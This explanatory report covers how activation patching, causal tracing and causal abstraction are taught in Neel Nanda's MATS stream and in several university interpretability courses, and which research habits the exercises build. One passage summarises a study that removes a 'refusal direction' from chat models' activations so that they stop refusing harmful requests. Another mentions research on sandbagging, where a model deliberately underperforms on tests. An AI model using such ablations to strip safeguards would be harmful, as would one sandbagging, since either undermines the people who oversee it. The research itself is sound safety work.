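Mentors differ in how much technical help they give. About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of their project, while the other half had mentors who engaged more with the implementation. A fellow in the first group who needed patching would have had to learn the code elsewhere, possibly from other fellows. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, a page about another stream, mentions study groups on mechanistic interpretability that fellows ran in earlier cohorts.

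### Nanda's stream, from training program to exploration phase

Nanda used to teach something closer to a course. In November and December 2023, 30 people joined his remote training phase. For the first three weeks, he lectured on core techniques and did research in front of the group. Participants worked on research challenges together, often programming in pairs, and joined reading groups on four papers, including the IOI paper. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose whom to keep mainly based on their results. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* describes his outline for this period as a five-week program of problems, experiments, readings and projects.

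The newer version still ends in a two-week sprint, but participants plan most of what comes before it. In August 2025 Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. Time spent studying beforehand didn't count toward the limit. He planned to take about 32 applicants into a five-week online exploration phase and about eight of those into a 12-week research phase in Berkeley. Participants work part time for the first three weeks of the exploration phase, dividing their time as they choose among reading papers, attending talks and doing small projects together. Ha (2025) announced the same format for the next round in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

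| MATS program | When the online phase ran | People in the online phase | People who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Mid-2023 | 19 | 9 |
| Winter 2023–24 | November–December 2023 | 30 | 10 |
| Winter 2026 | September–October 2025 | About 32 planned | About 8 planned |
| Summer 2026 | February–March 2026 | About 32 planned | About 8 planned |

The summer 2023 figures come from MATS (2023) and count only people who completed the online phase. Nearly half of them continued to the next phase, while later plans allow for about a quarter. Most people in Nanda's program therefore do only the online phase, so whatever they learn about patching, they learn there. Some continue their research after leaving. In the round before the August 2025 call, Nanda helped eight to ten such people write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found other mentors in MATS.

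The change in format affects how participants come across patching. In 2023 a participant might read the IOI paper because the group was reading it. In 2025 participants could still attend talks, but they didn't have to study any particular method. Nanda warned applicants that the newer format works well for some people and badly for others, and that he was only one person while there were more than 30 of them.

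The application also comes before any of this teaching, so even beginners have to run interpretability experiments on their own first. They can evidently learn enough to do so, since five of the eight fellows in the round before the August 2025 call had started with minimal experience in the field.

In the research phase, fellows work in pairs and aim to publish a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or about 18 hours over the 12 weeks. He sees his main contribution as research taste, the judgment to choose a good problem, abandon a dead end, or design an experiment that rules out other explanations. He also points out papers and techniques that a pair has missed. A mentor can therefore influence which method a pair chooses without teaching them how to code it.

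### Where patching comes in

In September 2025 Nanda listed activation patching among four techniques that every beginner in the field should learn. The others were:

- linear probes
- sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set
- maximum activating examples, which are the pieces of text that most strongly activate a given part of the model

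He wanted beginners to understand each one well enough to code it themselves on a simple model such as GPT-2 small, though they only needed to write code for using sparse autoencoders, not for training them. His optional extras were direct logit attribution and steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to push it toward some behavior. Path patching was in neither group. Someone who followed this list would learn roughly what a student learns from the easier half of ARENA's IOI notebook.

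Along with the list, Nanda gives beginners at most a month to learn the basics, including coding tutorials like ARENA's. He then wants them to start small research projects of one to five days each. He reasons that people notice what they need to know once they have a project, and can go back and learn it then. He also suggests explaining each technique to a language model that has a survey of the field in its context window, and revising the explanation until it is right.

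Applicants to Nanda's stream also get a folder of text files made for language models, with ARENA tutorials, the source code of the main software libraries, important papers and Nanda's own posts. He strongly encourages applicants to use language models for coding. An applicant can therefore ask a model for a patching experiment and get working code based on ARENA's, without having done ARENA's exercises. Nanda wants beginners to be able to write the code themselves, but the application doesn't directly test this, because it is a research project on a topic the applicant chooses.

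Participants preparing for a sprint in 2025 signed up for practice tasks on a shared list, which gives some idea of what people do with this freedom. The list's top recommendations were three ARENA tutorials: building a transformer, the IOI exercises, and induction heads in a two-layer model. Twelve people signed up for the IOI exercises, as many as for any task on the list. Fewer people chose harder patching tasks. Four signed up to look for a new circuit in GPT-2 small, using the IOI exercises as a base, three to write their own code for path patching between two heads, and two to replicate a known circuit in a larger model using attribution patching.

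These numbers fit the pattern at ARENA, where students are more likely to reach activation patching than path patching. But they are weak evidence, because fellows who signed up for a task may not have finished it, and those who didn't sign up may have already done it. For example, nobody signed up to build a transformer, although it was at the top of the list and is a common first exercise.

Participants also proposed ways to adapt patching to new questions, which is a better sign of understanding than reproducing a known plot. One suggested taking the patched activations from a fine-tuned version of the same model instead of from a second prompt. The prompt then stays the same, so any effect comes from what fine-tuning changed. Another suggested patching between correct and incorrect chains of reasoning, one step at a time, to find the step that leads to a wrong answer.

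By 2026 the stream no longer required work on a model's internals. Some of its projects use what Neel Nanda calls "simpler black box methods", such as reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and making careful changes to it. Activation patching is one option among several. Nanda tells applicants to start with the obvious approach, but he still considers causal interventions a powerful form of rigor.

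### What patching does in papers from the program

*Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, re-examines head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. They found that the head also suppresses copying in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score, which usually improves the model's predictions.

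To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, they compared two ablations. One was a mean ablation of the whole head. The other removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They then measured how far each one moved the model's predictions from the original:

share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the whole head is ablated)

The result was 76.9%. If the head did nothing but copy suppression, removing everything else would change nothing and the share would be 100%. The researchers chose ablation over swaps between matched prompts. Ablation suits a question about what the head does across all kinds of text.

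*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, a paper from the winter 2023–24 MATS program, uses patching to test three circuits that other researchers had published, including the one for IOI. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resample ablation, or noising, to see what each circuit does without the rest of the model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's.

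Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test compares averages over many sentences, so a circuit can pass it and still fail badly on some of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead looked for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model differed most. The IOI circuit failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary sentences from the original task, and so did a circuit for completing documentation in computer code. This use of patching is more demanding than the standard exercise because the researchers were looking for failures in a finished result.

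Researchers rarely know the true circuit in a real model, so they can't be sure that patching has found it. *InterpBench*, from the same program, provides small transformers trained to have known circuits. During training, interchange interventions push the network's internal steps to match those of a chosen algorithm. The paper introduces a stricter version of this training that also stops parts outside the circuit from affecting the output. Anyone can then run an interpretability method on these models and check its results against the known circuit.

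Other projects intervene on activations without patching. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, asks what makes chat models turn down harmful requests. The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, r. They then removed this direction from the residual stream:

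x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x is the activation and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the component along r̂ and keeps the rest. In 13 open chat models, this largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Unlike activation patching, this method uses no activations from a second run, so it works on any prompt without needing a matched one. Nanda counts this work among the most notable results from his stream and credits it with inspiring projects at several leading AI companies.

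More recent work sometimes intervenes on text. *Thought Branches* (2026), one of the papers in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, studies reasoning models by resampling. The researchers have the model regenerate its reasoning many times from a chosen point, then compare the outcomes. Like patching, this method tests for causal effects, but it doesn't require access to activations. Training in patching could help someone design such a study, although they wouldn't use any patching code.

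### Where the fellows went

By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in about three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Of those 50, seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Nanda gave these figures in a call for applications, where he had reason to choose impressive ones, and they don't show which methods these people now use. MATS reports that 75% of all its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

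Arthur Conmy already knew patching when he began working with Nanda, because he had co-written the IOI paper. He worked at Redwood Research, took part in MATS, and then joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, where by August 2025 he led a group on applied interpretability. The MATS page *Arthur Conmy* lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic. He now mentors his own MATS stream, which compares interpretability techniques with simpler baselines. He also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda has no room for, so the two streams recruit partly from the same pool.

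Callum McDougall's career links MATS to ARENA, which MATS listed in 2023 among the organizations its alumni had founded. He was the first author of *Copy Suppression*, and by January 2026 he was working on interpretability at Google DeepMind. The two programs have influenced each other. According to *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, ARENA's sparse autoencoder exercises were released before the rest of the curriculum because their author had spoken to Nanda and others in MATS's interpretability streams.

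Joseph Bloom worked under Nanda in the winter 2023–24 program, which included the lectures and the IOI reading group. He used to maintain TransformerLens. According to MATS, he is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. His team has published work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

These three were unusually well placed, so their careers are a poor guide to a typical fellow's. MATS (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 123 alumni, although they chose whether to respond, and those who had done well were probably more likely to. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey put technical and research skills in a single category, so the 32 could include people who learned a method like patching as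 well as people who mainly learned how to choose a project.

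## Do university courses teach the same causal methods?

University courses teach the same basic operation as ARENA, copying activations from one run of a model into another, but they use it to answer different questions. David Bau's Neural Mechanics course at Northeastern University first uses it to find where in a model a piece of information matters. CS 221M at Stanford, whose instructors include Thomas Icard and Atticus Geiger, focuses more on testing whether a model follows a particular algorithm. Both courses are from spring 2026.

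Three other courses help show how typical these two are. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) is a seminar taught in the same term as Bau's course. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group run by the statistician William Fithian. *Software Project* (2025), at Saarland University in Germany, spends one week on patching MLPs and the next on finding circuits of attention heads.

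| Course | First patching paper on the schedule | Usual term for patching | Software | Assessed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Mechanics, Northeastern | The ROME paper | Activation patching, causal tracing | nnsight | A team research paper |
| CS 221M, Stanford | None until week 5, after the first patching lectures | Interchange intervention | Course notebooks | Participation (25%) and a reimplemented figure (75%) |
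| Actionable Interpretability, Northeastern | Heimersheim and Nanda | Activation patching | An introductory notebook | Presentations and critiques (40%), participation (10%) and a project (50%) |
| AI Interpretability, Berkeley | The ROME paper, with Heimersheim and Nanda | Activation patching | None listed | None listed |
| Software Project, Saarland | None listed | Activation patching | Not named | A short report and code |

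The assessed work differs as much as the reading. According to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, students rebuild one key figure from a published paper and explain it clearly enough for a classmate to follow. This is close to ARENA's exercises, where students also know what the result should look like. Northeastern University (2026) teams computer scientists with a PhD student from another field to study how a language model represents a concept from that field. These teams have to design their own prompt pairs, and nobody knows in advance what the plot should show.

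### Causal tracing at Northeastern

Students in Neural Mechanics reach patching in week 5. They start with the ROME paper, in which Meng and colleagues looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, such as the city that the Space Needle is in. Causal tracing has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and save the activations. The model answers "Seattle".
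2. Run the same sentence again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model no longer knows which landmark the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value.
4. Do this for every layer and token position, and plot how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back each time.

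The course notes, Northeastern University's *Week 5*, score each restored activation by its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 5%, and restoring one vector raises it to 45%. That vector's indirect effect is then 40 percentage points. Averaging this effect over many facts gives the average indirect effect.

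The notes tell students to add noise to every token, but in his lecture Bau adds it only to the name, as in the ROME paper. Adding noise to every token also corrupts the question the model is supposed to answer, so a single restored vector has to make up for far more lost information.

The two regions that stood out in the ROME experiments were the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name and the attention layers near the end of the model at the last word of the sentence. Bau (2026) takes this as evidence that the MLPs retrieve the fact and attention then carries it to where it is used. He told his class that most researchers believe the MLPs retrieve the fact, but that nobody has fully proved it.

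Bau demonstrated the idea live with two sentences instead of noise. He gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J "Miles Davis plays the" and "Yo-Yo Ma plays the", and copied the vector at "Davis" onto "Ma", one layer at a time. Patching the first layer made both "trumpet" and "cello" unlikely, because the input had in effect become "Yo-Yo Davis". Patching around layer 12 switched the answer to "trumpet". Patching the last layers left it as "cello", because the model had already moved the information from the name to the last word. Bau pointed out that this was only one pair of sentences.

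He ran this in a web tool where students choose two words and connect them with an arrow, without programming. Then he showed the same experiment in nnsight, his group's library for reading and changing activations. The patch is one line that assigns a saved value to a layer's output.

The week's reading also covers function vectors, which represent tasks instead of facts. A researcher extracts a vector from examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, then adds it to the model's activations on a new prompt to see whether the model performs the task.

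In class, students try to find where a model processes puns, which is harder than tracing a fact. They can track the probability of a one-word answer such as "Seattle", but a joke has no single right answer, so they need another measure, such as the output of a trained probe. It is also hard to remove a pun without changing anything else. The notes pair "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" with "Time passes like an arrow; fruit falls like a stone", which changes three words, although the advice in the same notes is to change only the thing being studied.

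### Path patching and the three inputs of a head

Neural Mechanics assigns the IOI paper in week 8, but students have already heard about path patching by then, because Bau introduced it in week 5 with another experiment from the ROME paper. The researchers restored an activation at the name but held the later MLPs at their noisy values, so that the restored information couldn't pass through them. Most of the effect disappeared, while holding the attention layers instead made much less difference. Bau compared the test to driving someone to the gym every morning and then locking the door, which would show that exercise wasn't the reason for their weight loss if they still lost weight.

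In Northeastern University's *Week 8*, path patching has a further use, which is to show how one attention head influences another. The earlier head can change the later one's queries, keys or values, and the IOI circuit has an example of each:

| Input of the later head | What the earlier head changes | Example from the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the later head looks for | S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from "John" |
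| Key | Which earlier words match | Previous token heads mark the word after the first "John", so that induction heads find it |
| Value | What the later head copies | Duplicate token heads supply the information that S-inhibition heads carry to the last word |

To tell these apart, the student patches the earlier head's contribution into only one input at a time. If patching the query restores 60% of the behavior and patching the key or the value restores almost none of it, the earlier head mainly changes which positions the later head attends to. More than one input can matter, so the student should test all three.

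The 2026 notes wrongly describe the name movers in their own example as receiving the signal through their keys. In *Circuit Discovery*, a page from an earlier Northeastern course, Yao and Prakash (2024) say that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, as Wang and colleagues found. A student who ran the three patches would discover the mistake. Yao and Prakash also link to a notebook inspired by Nanda's demonstration, which ARENA's IOI exercises also grew out of.

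However, the week 8 exercise may not give students the chance to practice path patching. It mainly uses a gradient method related to attribution patching to score every attention head for its importance to puns. Students then patch the top five heads all at once. The notes call this step path patching, but it is activation patching on a group of heads, since it doesn't isolate any connection between them. Students also read about ACDC, an algorithm that automates path patching by testing each connection in turn and deleting those with little effect.

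Bau told the class that path patching "might be overused", that its results can be noisy, and that researchers should compare them with a good baseline. None of the other four schedules lists path patching as a topic. Like participants in ARENA and MATS, university students seem much more likely to practice activation patching than path patching.

### Causal abstraction at Stanford

Stanford's CS 221M covers probes and then interventions. Its *interventions* lecture uses a tiny hand-built network that outputs the larger of two numbers to explain why a student might swap activations instead of setting them to zero. Given 3 and 5, the network computes how much the first exceeds the second (0, because it doesn't) and how much the second exceeds the first (2). It then uses the nonzero result to block the smaller number.

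If a student sets that 2 to zero, the network blocks neither number and outputs their sum, 8, because zero here means "don't block" rather than "no information". If the student instead copies in both differences from a run on 8 and 2, where the first number is larger, the network blocks the second number and outputs 3. It behaves as if the first number were larger, which suggests that the two differences together store which number is larger.

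This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, and causal abstraction turns it into a test of a whole algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two and then adds the third. Call the intermediate sum S. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, which is the input that receives the swap, and (4, 5, 6) as the source, which supplies the new value, the test works like this:

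1. Work through the hypothesis by hand. For the base, S = 3 and the output is 6. For the source, S = 9 and the output is 15.
2. Replace the base's S with the source's. The hypothesis now predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
3. In the real network, choose the activation that supposedly holds S. Copy its value from the source run into the base run.
4. Check whether the network outputs 12.

Neither input produces 12 on its own. In ordinary activation patching, the student measures how far the output moves toward the other run's answer, here 15. An interchange intervention instead has a specific target, 12, and overshooting it counts as a failure.

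The student repeats this with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in which the network and the hypothesis agree after the swap:

IIA = (number of pairs where the patched network gives the predicted output) / (number of pairs tested)

If the network gives the predicted output for 83 of 100 pairs, its IIA is 83%. A network can add every set of numbers correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may compute the answers in a different way.

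The choice of pairs matters a great deal. In the example above, getting 12 doesn't show that the activation holds the sum of the *first* two numbers. The sum of any two would give the same result, because each number in the source is exactly 3 higher than its counterpart in the base. The Stanford AI Lab's version has (1, 3, 5) as its base and avoids this problem:

| What the activation holds | Output with base (1, 2, 3) | Output with base (1, 3, 5) |
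|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| First number only | 9 | 12 |
| Second number only | 9 | 11 |
| Third number only | 9 | 10 |
| **First plus second** | **12** | **14** |
| First plus third | 12 | 13 |
| Second plus third | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

The source is (4, 5, 6) in both columns. With the second base, only the original hypothesis gives 14.

Stanford's CS 221M has a lecture on choosing pairs of base and source inputs, *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*. It lists three criteria for a good pair: the variable should have different values in the base and the source, swapping it should change the predicted output, and swapping some other variable should not lead to the same prediction.

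The lecture then applies the criteria to IOI. The base is "Alice and Bob went to the library. Bob gave a book to", and the source is the same except that it starts with "Bob and Alice". The right answer is "Alice" in both. When the model detects that Bob's name is repeated, it might store the name itself or a pointer to where the name first appeared. If it stores the name, patching the source's activation into the base changes nothing, because the repeated name is "Bob" in both. If it stores a pointer, the patched pointer leads to the first name in the base, which is "Alice", so the model should treat Alice as the repeated name and output "Bob".

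ARENA's usual score doesn't work for this experiment because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is close to zero here since both sentences have the same answer. So although students at ARENA and Stanford may study the same circuit in the same model, ARENA students learn which heads matter, while Stanford students learn to test what the information passing between those heads represents.

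### Distributed alignment search

A single activation vector may hold several variables at once, spread across many of its numbers. Swapping the whole vector changes all of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which direction in the vector corresponds to the variable in the hypothesis, and swaps only the part along that direction:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · r) r

Here h is the activation and r is the learned direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose the base activation is (1, 2), the source activation is (6, 2), and r is (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (5, 0), and its component along r is 3. The new activation is (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4), which matches the source along r and the base at right angles to r. If a variable needs more than one direction, DAS learns several at right angles to each other.

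Geiger's CS 221M lecture, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses two-digit addition to explain the training. The hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The base problem, 17 + 25, requires a carry, while the source problem, 30 + 47, doesn't. If the hypothesis is right and the student replaces only the base's carry value with the source's, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

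At first r is random, so the patched model may give a different answer, such as 98. Training then adjusts r to make 32 more likely and repeats this over many pairs. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the direction r changes. The student should then measure IIA on pairs not used in training, because r may fit the training pairs by luck. Even a high score on new pairs doesn't show that the model normally uses r, because a search this flexible can find directions that it doesn't normally use.

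### What each method lets a student conclude

Causal tracing shows where information matters, but not what the information is. In Bau's demonstration, the vector at "Davis" in layer 12 made the model output "trumpet", but he told the class that the vector could stand for Miles Davis or only for some trumpet player. A student could test which by patching it into "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the city of". The model might answer with Davis's birthplace if the vector identifies him, but it shouldn't if the vector only means "trumpet player".

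That follow-up is a small test of a stated hypothesis, and Bau also taught this kind of reasoning later in the same lecture. He described a model processing two texts about boxes. In the first, box A holds a doll. In the second, box A holds a peach and box H holds a lamp. A researcher copies the vector at "A" in the first text onto "H" in the second, and Bau asked what the model should then output as the contents of box H. If the vector stores the box's contents, the model should output "doll". If it stores only the box's name, the model should look up box A in the second text and output "peach".

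Causal abstraction supports a more specific conclusion, that an algorithm predicts how the model behaves when someone changes its internal values. But the conclusion covers only the pairs the student tested, and another algorithm may make the same predictions. The student also needs to start with a hypothesis and a place in the model to test it. A large model has too many places to test them all, so the Stanford AI Lab researchers used probes and attribution methods to narrow the search. Causal tracing can also narrow the search, and it needs only a prompt and a known answer, so it makes sense to use it first and then test what the important activations represent.

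Stanford's CS 221M teaches both activation patching and path patching. Its *Causal Mediation Analysis* lecture replaces activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" with ones from a sentence about the Tokyo Tower, and measures how far the model's answer shifts from "France" toward "Japan". It then combines two patches, one that brings in "Tokyo" from the Tokyo Tower sentence and one that brings in the idea of a city from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Together they should make the model answer "Tokyo", which isn't the answer to any of the three prompts. The lecture also lists the method's limits, including the computation it requires and the need for a well-matched pair of prompts for each aspect of a behavior.

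Geiger sees less of a divide than the two syllabuses suggest. In his talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, he argues that causal abstraction can accommodate everything in mechanistic interpretability. On this view, causal tracing tests a very simple hypothesis with three variables, where the input affects something in the middle, which affects the output. The two exercises still aren't equivalent for a student, because tracing effects through a model doesn't require writing down an algorithm that could turn out to be wrong.

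### Different words for the same swap

A student who moves between these courses has to relearn the vocabulary:

| | ARENA | Neural Mechanics | CS 221M |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap | Activation patching | Activation patching | Interchange intervention |
| Run that supplies the activation | Clean, when denoising | Source, or clean | Source |
| Run that receives it | Corrupted, when denoising | Target, or corrupted | Base |
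| Typical score | Share of the logit difference recovered | Change in the probability of the right answer | Share of predictions that come true |

Bau explained that "clean" and "corrupted" imitate medical studies, which compare healthy and sick patients. He finds the words a little confusing, since a sentence about Yo-Yo Ma has nothing wrong with it, and sometimes prefers "source" and "target". He also told students that the two runs are interchangeable. The labels can be swapped when both prompts are ordinary sentences, but noising and denoising can still give different results.

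The word "noise" is also used inconsistently. The Northeastern notes use "noise patching" for replacing an activation with random noise or zeros to see what breaks, but "noising" in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense need not involve random noise. Causal tracing uses random noise and still counts as denoising in their sense.

### Do instructors teach the methods they invented?

The two main courses fit this explanation well. Bau co-wrote the ROME paper, and the other two papers in his first week on patching, on function vectors and entity tracking, also come from his lab. He told students that his group had invented path patching before others renamed it, though the ROME paper credits the underlying idea to Pearl. At Stanford, Icard and Geiger helped develop causal abstraction, and two more of the course's instructors, Amir Zur and Jing Huang, also work on it. A Stanford course on language understanding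 already had slides on interchange interventions by 2022. In a lecture for a version of that course, Christopher Potts told students that he had been "heavily involved with developing these methods".

The other Northeastern course, from the same term, shows that instructors teach patching differently even within one university. Its students first meet patching in the second class, through Heimersheim and Nanda's guide. They don't read the ROME paper until April, in a class on editing a model's weights. Its schedule doesn't list the IOI paper.

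Fithian's Berkeley reading group covers a broader selection of methods, none of which he invented. Participants read the ROME paper and Heimersheim and Nanda's paper in week 5, then read about causal scrubbing in week 10 and causal abstraction in week 11. We would expect this if inventors favor their own methods and other instructors choose well-known ones. But only two of the courses are taught by inventors, and it is hard to tell whether they choose a method because they invented it or because they know it well and already have slides, code and assistants for it. Inventors also teach other people's work. Bau spends a week on circuits that other groups discovered, and Stanford's first lecture on causal methods covers causal tracing as well as Vig and colleagues' patching.

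The two groups also work together. Bau and Nikhil Prakash from Northeastern, along with Huang and Zur, are among the coauthors of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for interpretability methods. One track is for methods that aim to recover the causal pathways behind a behavior, and the other is for those that aim to recover specific causal variables. The tracks roughly match the two courses' specialties.

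Stanford also filled most of the second half of CS 221M with guest lectures. The schedule included Bau, Nanda, Potts, Huang and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. Students could hear from people behind several competing approaches in a single term, which few ARENA or MATS participants can do. The course had more than 200 applicants, far more than its staff had expected or could admit. But the guest lectures don't come with the guided notebooks of the first five weeks. Students who miss one of the earlier classes have to complete its exercises, while those who miss a guest lecture write 200 words about one of the speaker's papers.

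## Which habits do the exercises teach, and are they sound?

ARENA's IOI exercise fixes seven choices in advance. It supplies closely matched prompts, a one-token answer, and the logit difference as the score, and it mostly uses one direction of patching. The student then changes one component at a time in a small model to recover a circuit that researchers have already mapped.

Most of these choices suit the exercise's purpose, which is a first look at a behavior. *How ARENA course material gets made* says the goal is for people to understand what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish this from confirmatory patching, which changes many components at once to check that a proposed circuit leaves nothing out. The habits become risky when a researcher also relies on them for confirmation.

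### Matched prompts

A single sentence activates many circuits at once. In IOI, for example, something in the model makes it expect a name, regardless of which name is right. *How to think about activation patching* argues that the main point of patching is to separate the circuit being studied from the others. Most of the other circuits do the same thing in both of the matched sentences, so swapping activations between the sentences changes only what depends on the names.

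The main alternative to swapping in another name is adding random noise, as causal tracing does. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on factual recall, using 145 pairs of prompts from the ROME paper's data and a larger version of GPT-2. They restored the MLPs in five neighboring layers at a time, at the last token of the name. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the ROME paper's claim that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the fact. With a swapped name, the peak was barely noticeable. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with a swapped name.

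Their IOI experiments suggest why. On clean sentences, the name movers give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves these heads working normally, with the two names in reversed roles. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers, brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the usual scale) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information about which name was repeated.

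Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, though. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever possible, though they don't call the noise results illusory. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the strength of the noise matters, because the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the ROME paper. ARENA's habit of swapping tokens is therefore better supported than the noise method that Northeastern's Neural Mechanics students see first.

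Students still need to know that one matched pair shows only part of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. Using swapped names and the logit difference, they got different heads depending on which names they changed:

| Change to the sentence | Heads that raise the score | Heads that lower it |
|---|---|---|
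| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The first two names become random ones | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

ARENA's students make the change in the top row. By this criterion, it misses two of the three name movers, while the other change finds all three but none of the S-inhibition heads. All the heads in the table belong to the published circuit, but the two sweeps together find only 9 of its 26. Zhang and Nanda take such gaps as a sign that Wang and colleagues needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection to find the rest.

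### The logit difference and one-token answers

The choice of score can also cause researchers to miss a head. After the swap in Zhang and Nanda's IOI test, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of about 0.027, and restoring head 11.10 produced a drop of 0.022, so Zhang and Nanda missed it. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected 11.10 when they used it in the same experiment.

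In factual recall, the score changed which words seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the last token of a name with the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more. With noise, changing the score reverses the ranking of the two positions. The ROME paper's emphasis on the last token therefore depends partly on its use of probability as the score.

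Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs together, and the logits follow that sum fairly directly. The same contribution from a head can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on its starting value. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, that answer's probability rises from 0.2% to about 1.5% when another answer starts with nearly all the probability, but from 30% to about 76% when the probability is spread more evenly.

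The logit difference can reward a patch for damaging the model, and the standard exercise makes this problem worse. In a corrupted run the model gives the wrong name a higher logit, so any patch that damages the model enough to make the two logits equal will improve the score. In the TransformerLens demonstration, a patch that wiped out all information about the names would count as recovering half the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit of each name separately, since a useful patch should raise "Mary" as well as lower "John".

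The score also leaves out every other word, so a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still continue the sentence with something else. GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but when Mueller and colleagues tested models that could produce any word, it gave the right name 92% of the time, and the far larger Llama-3.1 8B only 69% of the time.

The one-token answer makes this scoring easy, but it also limits which questions a researcher can ask. Mueller and colleagues left two models out of the arithmetic tests because those models split numbers into digits, so an answer like 38 takes two tokens. Northeastern's pun exercise is a harder version of this problem. Researchers can use KL divergence to compare the model's entire output before and after a patch, though it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores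 for every experiment, because scoring takes little computation once the model has run. When the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

### Noising and denoising as evidence

ARENA's notebook mostly uses denoising, according to arena-in-12-weeks. Whether this is enough depends on how the components are connected. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where A and B both feed into C, the results look like this if an intact behavior scores 1 and a broken one scores 0:

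| What C needs | Score after denoising A alone | Score after noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0 (still broken) | 0 (now broken) |
| Either A or B | 1 (restored) | 1 (still intact) |

A researcher who only denoises will overlook parts that work together, and one who only noises will overlook parts that can replace each other.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of what a successful denoising result leaves out. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are necessary. Of these, denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring any one of the others leaves part of the neuron's input corrupted.

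Yet restoring the neuron brings back the entire behavior, because its saved value comes from a run in which everything before it was clean. This doesn't show that the neuron produces the behavior alone. A successful denoising patch identifies a place that the necessary information passes through, which may be the end of a long process. The same is true of the bright cells at the last word in late layers of the IOI heatmap. By then the vector there contains most of what the model has computed, so restoring it would help however the model computed its contents.

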